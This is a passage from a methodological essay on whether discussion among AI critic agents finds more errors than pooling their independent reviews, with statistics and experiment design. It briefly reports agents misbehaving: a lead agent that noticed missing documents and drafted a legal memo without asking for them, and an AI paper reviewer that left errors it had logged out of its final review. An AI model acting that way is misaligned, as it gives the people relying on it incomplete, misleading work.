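Their inequality describes a single item in the answer, such as the verdict on one table cell. Let p_g be the chance that the generator's first answer is right, p_c the chance that the critic judges it correctly, and p_r the chance that the generator repairs a mistake properly once the critic has caught it. Debate helps when

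(1 − p_g) p_c p_r > p_g (1 − p_c).

The left side is the chance that debate corrects a wrong answer, and the right side is the chance that it spoils a right one. Suppose the generator is right 80% of the time and repairs half of the mistakes that the critic catches. With a critic that is right 90% of the time, debate corrects 9% of all answers and spoils 8%. With a critic that is right only 80% of the time, it corrects 8% and spoils 16%.

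For a whole task, they multiply the difference between the two sides by the number of items, by α (how often the generator accepts the critic's feedback) and by 1 − ρβ, where ρ measures how much the items depend on one another and β is the number of later items that one bad objection corrupts. The last factor is below one, so it makes the predicted harm smaller, although they use it to explain why bad criticism does extra harm when each step depends on earlier ones.

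On 100 tables with planted errors, debate raised Claude 4 Sonnet's F1 for error detection from 19.1% to 46.5%. Precision rose from 27.9% to 68.5% and recall from 17.2% to 44.1%. Debate used about six times as many tokens. When the task was to write a sequence of cleaning operations, debate lowered the scores of all four models by 1.6 to 15.5 points, though none of these drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

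The detection result is some of the best evidence that discussion can help AI critics find errors, but the study did not compare it with a pool. Its closest control was a majority vote over five independent answers, which scored 17.6%, slightly below a single answer. The five answers were so similar that pooling them would probably not have matched the debate. On average, two answers shared 68% of the cells that either flagged, so all five together flagged at most about 1.8 times as many cells as one. If the extra flags were no more accurate than the rest, the pool's recall would have been about 30% at most. But the debate used more than twice as many tokens as the five answers.

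Part of the benefit may have come from answer formatting. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to gain 31 points from debate, but working alone it had scored zero on 87 of the 100 tables because the scoring program could not read its answers. Stricter formatting instructions reduced its gain to 1.4 points.

Parmar and colleagues also checked their inequality against 19 published comparisons in seven fields, and report that debate never hurt where they predicted it would help. They list ten of these comparisons. In eight, they predicted a benefit and the original researchers had found one. In the other two, they predicted harm or no effect, and the results were mixed.

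This is a weak test, because they labelled p_c only as "high" or "low", and the studies' results were already public when they did so. In one of their own tasks, matching records that refer to the same thing, the generator was right 98% of the time. Debate could help only if the critic were right more often than that, and we can't tell from the label "high" whether it was. For error detection, they estimated p_c from the debate's precision, which is part of the result they wanted to predict.

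Their inequality tests whether debate helps, which is a narrower question than the one about budgets. In error detection, a rescue is a gained error or a removed false alarm, and a spoiled item is a lost error or a new false alarm. With equal weights, debate therefore helps when G + F > L, where F is again a net figure. This is the budget inequality with V = c and U and A set to zero. In the smaller code base above, the meeting rescues 15 items and spoils two, so it easily passes this test, even though further readings would be worth nearly twice as much.

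### Diminishing returns from further readings

A meeting needs fewer gains to beat pooling when U is small, and developers can estimate U from the readings they already have. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves a limit for interchangeable critics, such as repeated runs of one model with the same prompt. If S errors were each found by only one of k critics, the next critic will add at most S/k new errors on average.

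The proof is short. Any error that critic k + 1 adds to the pool is one that the first k − 1 critics also missed. Since the critics are interchangeable, critic k + 1 should find no more of these than critic k did, and the ones critic k found are its lone findings, which average S/k. If the three file-server critics are copies of one model, their four lone findings mean that a fourth copy should add no more than about 1.3 errors. (The eighth reading's gain in Dong's experiment is the same fraction.)

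Further readings may add little in hardware review. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports that models reviewing circuit designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. It recommends combining different models or settling disagreements by simulation rather than running one model again.

However, a small U may only mean that these critics have found every error they can, and then discussion will add as little as rereading. The developers could also spend the budget on a different critic, an option the limit does not cover. Dong's first three groups of critics never flagged 57 of the faulty programs, but after 40 readings by six groups, only 32 remained unflagged.

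AI experiments have measured how U declines, but the idea that meetings do better as it declines is an inference. Researchers could test it by holding one meeting after two readings and another after ten, and comparing each with more readings by the best available critic on the same budget. If the later meeting does no better against its comparison readings than the earlier one did, the inference is wrong.

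### Expensive false alarms

Further readings are worthwhile only if V/c exceeds A/U. At the rates in the example, A/U is about 1.1 when a third of the programs are faulty and about 28 when 2% are. Liu uses the same reasoning to compare ways of reviewing credit memos. If 2% of the checks concerned a real error, a majority vote over three readings would have the lowest expected loss until a missed error was 15 to 55 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the model. Above that threshold, keeping every flag from the three readings would be better.

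Neither of those methods involves discussion, so a meeting still has to beat a filter with the same budget. The belief that it can comes mainly from studies of people, such as those by Land, Sauer and Jeffery. The evidence from AI, such as the panels tested by Wang and colleagues, is less favourable. Researchers could test the condition by giving the same pool to a discussion and to a filter, then comparing how many false alarms each removes for every true error it loses. If the filter does at least as well, the need to avoid false alarms is no reason to hold a meeting.

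### Disputes that a test can settle

If critics can run the code, a critic with a true finding can prove it, and the others can disprove a false one. This should reduce L and increase F. AI experiments support part of this argument. When Parmar and colleagues gave the critic only text, debate lowered Claude's score for writing data-cleaning operations by 7.0 points compared with working alone. When the critic could run code on the table, the loss disappeared. When the generator also accepted only objections that cited specific evidence in the data, debate beat the single model by 5.3 points. A single model that could run code to check its own work did no better than one that couldn't.

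The separate critic clearly mattered, but the conversation may not have, since Jin and Chen's filter also runs programs to settle objections and does so without discussion. The benefit of running code can also be modest. In *FactReview* (2026), a system that checks the claims in scientific papers, removing the step that ran the papers' code raised the rate at which it wrongly supported claims from 6.5% to 8.0%.

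For a fair comparison, the critics in the meeting and the filter applied to the pooled critiques should have the same tools. Discussion could still have an advantage, because two critics who disagree may think of a test that neither would have run alone. If the tools help the pool as much as the meeting, they are not a reason to expect discussion to find more errors.

### Errors that need combined knowledge

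Suppose A has read only the file server's upload module, which sends file sizes in kilobytes, and B has read only the storage module, which expects bytes. Each module looks correct by itself, so A and B won't find the mismatch however often they reread their own modules, and U is zero for this error. They could find it by telling each other what they have read. This is the clearest theoretical case for a meeting, because pooled critiques omit facts that neither critic thought worth reporting.

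Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, gives a mathematical version. If K is the score of the better of two models and η measures the useful knowledge that only the other has, combining their knowledge improves the score by

√(K² + η²) − K.

With K = 0.8, the improvement is about 0.006 when η is 0.1 and 0.2 when η is 0.6. There is no improvement if both models have the same knowledge. The formula assumes that the debate combines all of the models' knowledge, so it gives an upper bound on what discussion could achieve. Young also shows that if the reward for winning the argument is too large, each model will stop contributing what the other needs.

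In practice, models often fail to share the information they have been given. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 tasks like Stasser and Titus's student-president problem, in which each group member holds a fact that the others need. Groups chose the right option 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single model that had all the facts. People had similar trouble on three of the tasks. Discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, but they reached 60.4% when they had all the facts.

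The models could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% when every agent had to disclose everything in the first round. Accuracy reached 80.0% when each agent instead shared one or two relevant facts per round and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Larger groups also gained less from an ordinary discussion. Groups of three agents gained about 35 points, while groups of seven gained less than one.

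Agents may not even ask for information they lack. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the lead agent on a legal task noticed that important documents were missing, including a letter that another agent held. It contacted nobody and drafted its memo without them.

But a critic that reads both modules can find the mismatch alone, and the figures of 80.7% and 30.1% suggest it would do so far more reliably than a meeting would. If the work is too long for one critic, or parts of it are confidential, each critic could write down the facts that other modules depend on, and another critic could read all the notes. Discussion seems necessary only when the critics can't tell in advance which facts matter.

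In these experiments, agents chose an option rather than listing errors. A closer test would plant some errors within single modules and others between modules, divide the modules among the critics, and compare what the critics find through discussion with what one critic finds by reading everyone's notes. If the critics in discussion find no more of the errors between modules than the single critic does, discussion has no special advantage.

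### No pressure to agree

Critics who list errors don't have to agree on them, so removing any pressure to agree should reduce L. The idea comes from research on human groups, and AI experiments support it for questions with one right answer. In the model in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), visible disagreement makes agents reconsider. If too many hide their doubts, the group can no longer recover from a wrong majority. Groups are most vulnerable when there are only two possible answers, because everyone who is wrong then supports the same one. This applies to judging whether a finding is a true error or a false alarm.

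Telling agents to disagree is another remedy, but it can lower accuracy. When Li and colleagues told one agent in four to dissent, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Critics who never have to concede may also keep all their false alarms, so F could fall along with L. The pressure can also lead critics to add false accusations. In Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' simulated trading firm, 82% of one model's votes named an innocent suspect alongside the real culprit.

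*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) describes a way to isolate the pressure to agree. Some agents reconsider their answers alone, some see only the other agents' positions, and some also see the reasons for those positions. Researchers could do the same with critics' findings, and tell half of the groups that they need not agree. If those groups withdraw as many true findings as the others, either the instruction did not remove the pressure or the pressure did not cause the withdrawals.

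### Lists that critics can add to but not cut

Developers can prevent the loss of findings by combining pooling with discussion. The critics first work alone, and a program stores their findings in a list. They then discuss the list and may add findings or attach comments, such as a test result or an objection, but cannot delete anything. Findings they add during the discussion should also be permanent, or the critics could talk one another out of them, as Qiu and Gill's critics did.

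This rule sets L to zero, but F can no longer be positive either, because nobody can remove a false alarm. If the discussion adds B false alarms, the meeting wins when

VG − cB > VU − cA.

Under this rule, a meeting has to be better than rereading at finding new errors. If it raised no new false alarms, the meeting in the example would be worth 240 minutes in either code base. With 200 correct programs, that is ten minutes more than the ordinary meeting, but less than the 440 minutes that further readings would bring. With 5,000 correct programs, it is 2,630 minutes less than the ordinary meeting, because the rule saves two errors but leaves 275 false alarms in the report. The rule improves on an ordinary meeting only when VL is greater than cF.

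A separate filter after the discussion can remove false alarms. It can also discard true errors, so L may no longer be zero in the final report, but the original list is kept. The same filter could follow further readings, so it is a reason to prefer discussion only if the critics' comments make it more accurate. The comments could also make it less accurate. If A and B attach their mistaken objection to error 6, a filter that counts opinions might discard that security hole, which the list was supposed to protect. A safer filter would discard a finding only when a comment cites evidence against it, much like Qiu and Gill's requirement to cite code.

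*Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) describes nearly the opposite design, for reviewing research papers. Its agents also start by working alone, but they then discard any comment that at least three of the other five agents oppose, and an agent can withdraw its own comment. The agents would probably drop a finding that only one of them understands.

If nothing can be removed from the list, discussion can't lose errors that critics have already found, but it is still a guess that discussing the list finds more errors than rereading does. The student inspections that used a shared electronic list are encouraging, though they had no comparison group that worked separately. No AI experiment seems to have compared such a list with pooled independent critiques on the same budget.

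## How to measure the difference

Anyone with access to a few models can test whether discussion helps a particular set of critics. The test could use 20 programs like the file server, each with 50 functions. Ten functions in each program contain one known error, for a total of 200 errors and 800 correct functions. Four critics read every program alone, and software saves their findings before any critic sees another's. The experiment then splits into four arms, which all start from the same saved findings.

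| Arm | What happens after the first readings | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Software merges the four lists | None |
| More readings | The critics read the program again with no record of earlier findings, and the new findings join the pool | Same as a meeting |
| Meeting | The critics discuss the findings and agree on a joint report | One meeting |
| Add-only meeting | The critics discuss the findings and can add to the list, but cannot delete anything | Same as a meeting |

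The same people could not take part in all four arms, because they would remember the meeting when they reread the document. When McCarthy and colleagues replaced the meeting with a second reading in 1995, they had to compare different teams, some of which may have been better to begin with. Software can restart the same AI critics from the same findings in each arm, so a lucky first reading helps every arm equally.

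Comparing the meeting with the pool shows how many errors the meeting added and how many it dropped. But the pool is cheaper, so a fair test compares the meeting with an arm that spends the same amount on extra independent readings. To match the spending, researchers can hold the meetings first and record their cost. If an average meeting costs as much as 4.6 readings, they can run five extra readings and interpolate between the results for four and five. Price is a better measure than the number of tokens, since providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes.

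Researchers should run the add-only meeting separately. They could approximate it by restoring deleted findings to the ordinary meeting's report, but critics may argue differently when they know that findings can't be deleted. All arms should use the same temperature and the same definition of an error. Meetings also vary by chance, so each one is worth running several times.

A study should report each arm's false-alarm rate along with its recall, because a change in method often changes both. When Dong had GPT-5.6 Terra review scientific programs, the prompt first described a whole research problem, although each program solved only one step. Eight readings flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. After Dong rewrote the prompt to describe only the relevant step, those figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. On recall alone, the clearer prompt looks worse. Developers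 who have both rates can apply the break-even inequality with their own costs.

Four arms allow six pairwise comparisons, and one may show a large difference by chance, so researchers should name the main comparison in advance. Dong fixed the hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before the first model call of each study, and five of the hypotheses failed.

### Where the list of true errors comes from

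To calculate recall, researchers need a list of the errors in a paper. Planting the errors gives the most complete list. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. It used three altered copies of each paper, each with at most four errors. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a wrong sign on a minor term, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. It also included an unaltered copy of each paper to count false alarms.

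Planted errors are often too easy to find. In *RTLReviewBench*, 12 models reviewed real and planted bugs in the same 42 circuit designs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* reports that the combined score for recall and precision fell from 0.847 on planted bugs to 0.066 on real ones. All the review systems in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. The first set of errors for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) was so basic that models immediately reached the top of the scale. Good replacements required deleting text from the papers as well as inserting mistakes.

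Errors that all four critics find alone reveal little about whether a meeting helps or harms, because discussion can't add them to the report and will seldom remove them. Planted bugs tend to affect only a few lines, with a median of five in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, so a list of them would contain few mismatches between modules. Those are the errors most likely to require critics to combine what they know, so a test with few of them could understate the benefit of meeting. Researchers should plant some mismatches too.

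Someone also has to check that the planted errors are errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* examined 40 of its planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, two invalid and five ambiguous. It also warns that a model asked to write errors may choose the kind that other models notice. One way to avoid this is to use real mistakes, as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) did with documents in which researchers had reinserted errors that arose during development.

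Tests can confirm natural errors, as Dong's hidden tests did, but they reveal only errors that change what a program does, so the list will leave out misleading comments and hard-to-maintain code. Tests can also be wrong. In *RTLReviewBench*, six of 120 supposedly faulty circuits worked properly but failed tests only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the models seemed to miss.

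A third source is errors that people discover after the work is finished. To build part of their benchmark, Yang and colleagues took bug fixes, looked up which earlier change had last touched the repaired lines, and treated that change as the source of the bug. This method can wrongly select a harmless reorganisation of the code, so they had a model check each case. In a hand check of 40 bugs from the whole benchmark, 37 were valid. Such errors are realistic, but the list over-represents those that bothered someone enough to report them. A critic's training data may also have included the fix. Agents did much worse on private code that could not have been in their training data, although finding the bugs there also more often required knowledge of the wider project.

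A list of errors drawn from the critics' own findings, after experts have verified them, overstates every arm's recall because it omits errors that no arm found. It can still show which arm found more, since the omitted errors would add nothing to any arm's count. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) has the same limitation. It compared nine attempts to pick out relevant publications, and its list of 316 relevant ones came from what the original screeners had put forward, so no publication on the list could have been missed by all nine.

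### When two findings are the same error

A workable rule is to count two findings as the same error if they identify the same cause and one repair would fix both. For example, one critic may report that the file server's path test accepts "/safedir-old", and another that the download function can expose private files. If the second critic traced the problem to the path test, both have found error 6.

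Matching by location alone gives credit for lucky guesses. *RTLReviewBench* examined the explanations in all 1,309 cases where a model had correctly called a circuit faulty, and 94% named the real bug. But Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty circuits faulty and correctly explained the bug in only 41%. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* therefore required the passage quoted in a comment to roughly contain the altered text, and then used a model to judge whether the comment described the same error.

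Several judges are safer than one. Zubeldia and colleagues used models from three companies, which agreed unanimously in 93.5% of cases. A judge given the whole paper then reviewed the doubtful cases and reversed 2.7% of all decisions. Yang and colleagues compared a similar panel with human judgements on 40 reviews and found a kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement among the judges alone would be weaker evidence, since they may all make the same mistake. The judges also shouldn't be told which arm produced a finding. A meeting's report may be more polished than a pooled list, so it helps to put all findings into the same format first.

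Functions on the "correct" list need checking too. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) planted security holes in code from GitHub and assumed that the original code had none, so if a model found a hole that was already there, it counted as a false alarm. In *RTLReviewBench*, all 12 models rejected one supposedly correct circuit, which turned out not to match its specification.

Checking whether apparent false alarms point to real errors can change the results considerably. Eight of the 12 flags that Dong's critic raised on supposedly correct scientific reports pointed to real flaws. Removing those eight reports lowers the false-alarm rate from 16.2% (12 of 74) to 6.1% (4 of 66). Without this check, the arm that finds the most real errors may seem to raise the most false alarms.

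Researchers can start by reading every objection to an item presumed correct. Zubeldia and colleagues sorted objections to their unaltered papers into real issues, false alarms and ambiguous cases. When the item is a program, running it can settle some objections. Dong tried this on 20 programs that had passed the hidden tests, using inputs from the critic's objections. Two programs gave a different answer from the reference solution, nine gave the same answers, and the objections to the other nine contained no usable input.

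### Comparing the arms error by error

Every arm reviews the same programs, so researchers can check which arms reported each error. Suppose the pool and the meeting give these results for the 200 errors.

| | In the meeting's report | Not in the meeting's report |
|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 72 | 30 |
| Not in the pool | 18 | 80 |

The pool contains 102 errors, a recall of 51%, and the meeting's report contains 90, or 45%, which is six percentage points lower. Since both arms started from the same findings, the 18 errors that appear only in the report are meeting gains, and the 30 that appear only in the pool are meeting losses.

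The 152 errors on which the arms agree say nothing about which is better. If the two were equally good, each of the other 48 would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that:

(30 − 18)²/(30 + 18) = 144/48 = 3.

A value of 3 corresponds to a p of about 0.08, which means that if the arms were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives about 0.11. The result leans towards the pool, but most researchers would not count it as established.

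The difference is six points, with a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 12.7. If researchers ignored the pairing and treated the arms as reviews of two separate sets of errors, the margin would grow from about 6.7 points to about 9.8. Adding 400 easy errors that both arms found would shrink the difference from six points to two and leave p at 0.08.

The same calculation works for comparing the meeting with the arm that has more readings, and for false alarms among the 800 correct functions. It is pointless for comparing the pool with the add-only meeting, because an add-only meeting keeps every error in the pool.

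### Errors in the same program

McNemar's test treats the 200 errors as independent, but each program contains ten of them, and a single meeting decides what happens to all ten. If one critic persuades the others that a whole module is outside the task, the report may lose several true findings at once. Suppose nine of the 30 losses came from one such meeting. Without that program, the count would be 21 losses to 18 gains, and the pool would lead by only three errors.

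A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each program has m errors, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two errors in the same program, the variance of the difference grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten errors per program and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the 200 errors carry as much information as about 105 independent ones. The interval widens to 6 ± 9.3 points, and p rises from 0.08 to about 0.21.

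Researchers rarely know ρ, so they resample whole programs. A computer draws 20 programs at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Zubeldia and colleagues resampled whole papers. Dong resampled whole programming problems because several programs solved the same problem.

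Dong also used a test that keeps related programs together. Here, it would randomly swap the labels "pool" and "meeting" for whole programs and count how often the gap was at least as large as the real one. In Dong's study of scientific code, even a fall in recall from 87.7% to 72.8% gave p = 0.0625, because the 81 faulty programs came from only 30 problems.

Resampling is less reliable when there are few errors or programs. In Dong's simulations, 95% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time when that rate was 3%. Resampling also doesn't show how much the results would change if the critics held the same meetings again. Repeating meetings on the same program can show this, but it doesn't increase the number of distinct errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) grouped repeated results by which of the 145 planted errors they concerned.

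The best remedy is to use more programs with fewer errors in each. If the arms disagreed on 24% of the errors, as they do here, detecting a true difference of six percentage points with 80% probability would take about 520 independent errors. With ten errors per program and a within-program correlation of 0.1, it would take about 990 errors, or roughly 100 programs.

### Estimating how many errors nobody found

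Outside an experiment, nobody has a complete list of errors. Biologists have a similar problem when they count wild animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. This method, capture-recapture, also works on lists of errors.

Suppose critic A finds 12 true errors and critic B finds ten, and six are on both lists. B found half of A's errors. If B found half of all the errors, there must be 20:

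12 × 10/6 = 20.

Together the critics found 16 different errors, so about four remain. The estimate depends heavily on recognizing when both critics describe the same error. If the researchers missed two of the six matches, they would estimate 30 errors in total instead of 20. They also have to remove false alarms from both lists before making the estimate.

According to Briand and colleagues, Eick and colleagues were the first to apply the method to software inspections, in the early 1990s. They used the lists reviewers had made before each meeting. They did not know the true number of errors, so they asked the reviewers whether the estimates seemed plausible, which is a weak check.

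Lists made after a discussion would give a misleading estimate. Suppose A and B talk and then write new lists of 14 and 13 errors, with all 13 of B's also on A's. The formula estimates a total of 14 × 13/13 = 14 errors, which implies that nothing is left to find. But the lists overlap because the critics told each other what they had found, and the estimate is lower than the 16 true errors they had found between them before talking.

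Even when critics make their lists before any contact, the formula usually underestimates the total number of errors, because critics tend to find the same easy ones. In the earlier example, two critics with the same strengths each found 30 of 100 errors and shared about 15, so the formula gives a total of about 59. They had found about 45 between them, so this estimate would leave 14 to find, when 55 actually remain. For the pair with opposite strengths, who shared only about three errors, the estimate is too high, at over 300.

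Chang and Zhang prove that the formula gives a minimum number of missed errors as long as one critic finding an error doesn't make the other less likely to find it. Specialised critics can violate this condition. In the example with lists of 12 and ten, A and B could conclude only that at least four errors remain and that their recall is at most 80%.

Briand and colleagues tested how accurate such estimates are. They used eight versions of requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known errors and each searched by six to eight NASA professionals working alone. For every possible team of two to six reviewers, they compared the estimated number of errors with the true number. The estimates were generally too low. With the jackknife, one of the better methods, the median estimate was 52% too low for two reviewers and 28% too low for three. They concluded that no method was accurate enough with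 fewer than four reviewers, and recommended the jackknife for four or more.

The jackknife allows for some errors being harder to find than others. Its simplest version takes the number of different errors that k critics found and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one critic found. The three file-server critics found six errors, including four that only one critic found, so the estimate is 6 + 4 × 2/3, or about 8.7. The true number was ten. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues found that most evaluations also recommended the jackknife, but that the field needed more experience of using it in practice.

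Correcting the estimates is difficult. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam reported better results when they sorted errors into groups and adjusted the estimates using past experience. In one version, they separated errors found by many reviewers from those found by few, which improved the estimates but still left them too low. Briand and colleagues multiplied each estimate by a factor based on earlier documents. This improved the average, but made some estimates too high and left others too low.

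The problem is worse for repeated readings by one model, because they share its blind spots. In Dong's main experiment, eight readings flagged 33 faulty programs, 17 of them only once. From these counts, the simple jackknife estimates a total of 33 + 17 × 7/8, or about 48 faulty programs, but there were actually 110.

Chang and Zhang show that measuring missed errors without assumptions about the critics requires checking items the critics did not flag. If the critics flag 200 of 1,000 functions, experts could examine a random sample of 192 from the other 800. This would estimate the number of missed faulty functions to within about 50, with 95% confidence. The estimate would be useful if the critics missed hundreds of faulty functions, but of little use if they missed only 20.

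### What to record for each finding

Researchers can calculate all of these figures from a log with one entry per finding. For error 6 in the file server, the entry might look like this.

| What to record | Entry for error 6 |
|---|---|
| Location and explanation | The path test accepts "/safedir-old" |
| Who found it | Critic C, with its model, prompt and temperature |
| When | First reading, before any contact |
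| Who else found it before contact | Nobody, so it is a lone finding |
| Evidence that it is true | The program opened a file in "/safedir-old" |
| What happened to it | C withdrew it during the discussion |
| Why | A and B objected that the program converts paths to absolute form; nobody ran a test |

McCarthy and colleagues had reviewers record each finding on a paper form, with the phase of the inspection, the page and line, a description, and whether it was a true error. The researchers then made a table with a column for each error and a row for each reviewer and for the team. In one inspection, a reviewer had found error 21 but the team's row did not include it, so it was a meeting loss. Error 32 appeared only in the team's row, so it was a meeting gain.

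The reason for dropping a finding needs its own field, because different losses have different remedies. In *ProReviewer* (2026), an AI reviewer of scientific papers noted some errors in its working log but left them out of its final review. Copying every log entry into the report would prevent that, but preventing a critic from withdrawing a finding after a mistaken objection requires a rule about evidence. A finding can also be lost when someone merges two different errors into one.

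When a critic withdraws a finding, the log should keep the messages it read just before, along with its explanation. The explanation alone is not enough because models often change their answers before they write any reasoning. Researchers can then repeat the step with the objection removed from those messages and see whether the critic still withdraws the finding.
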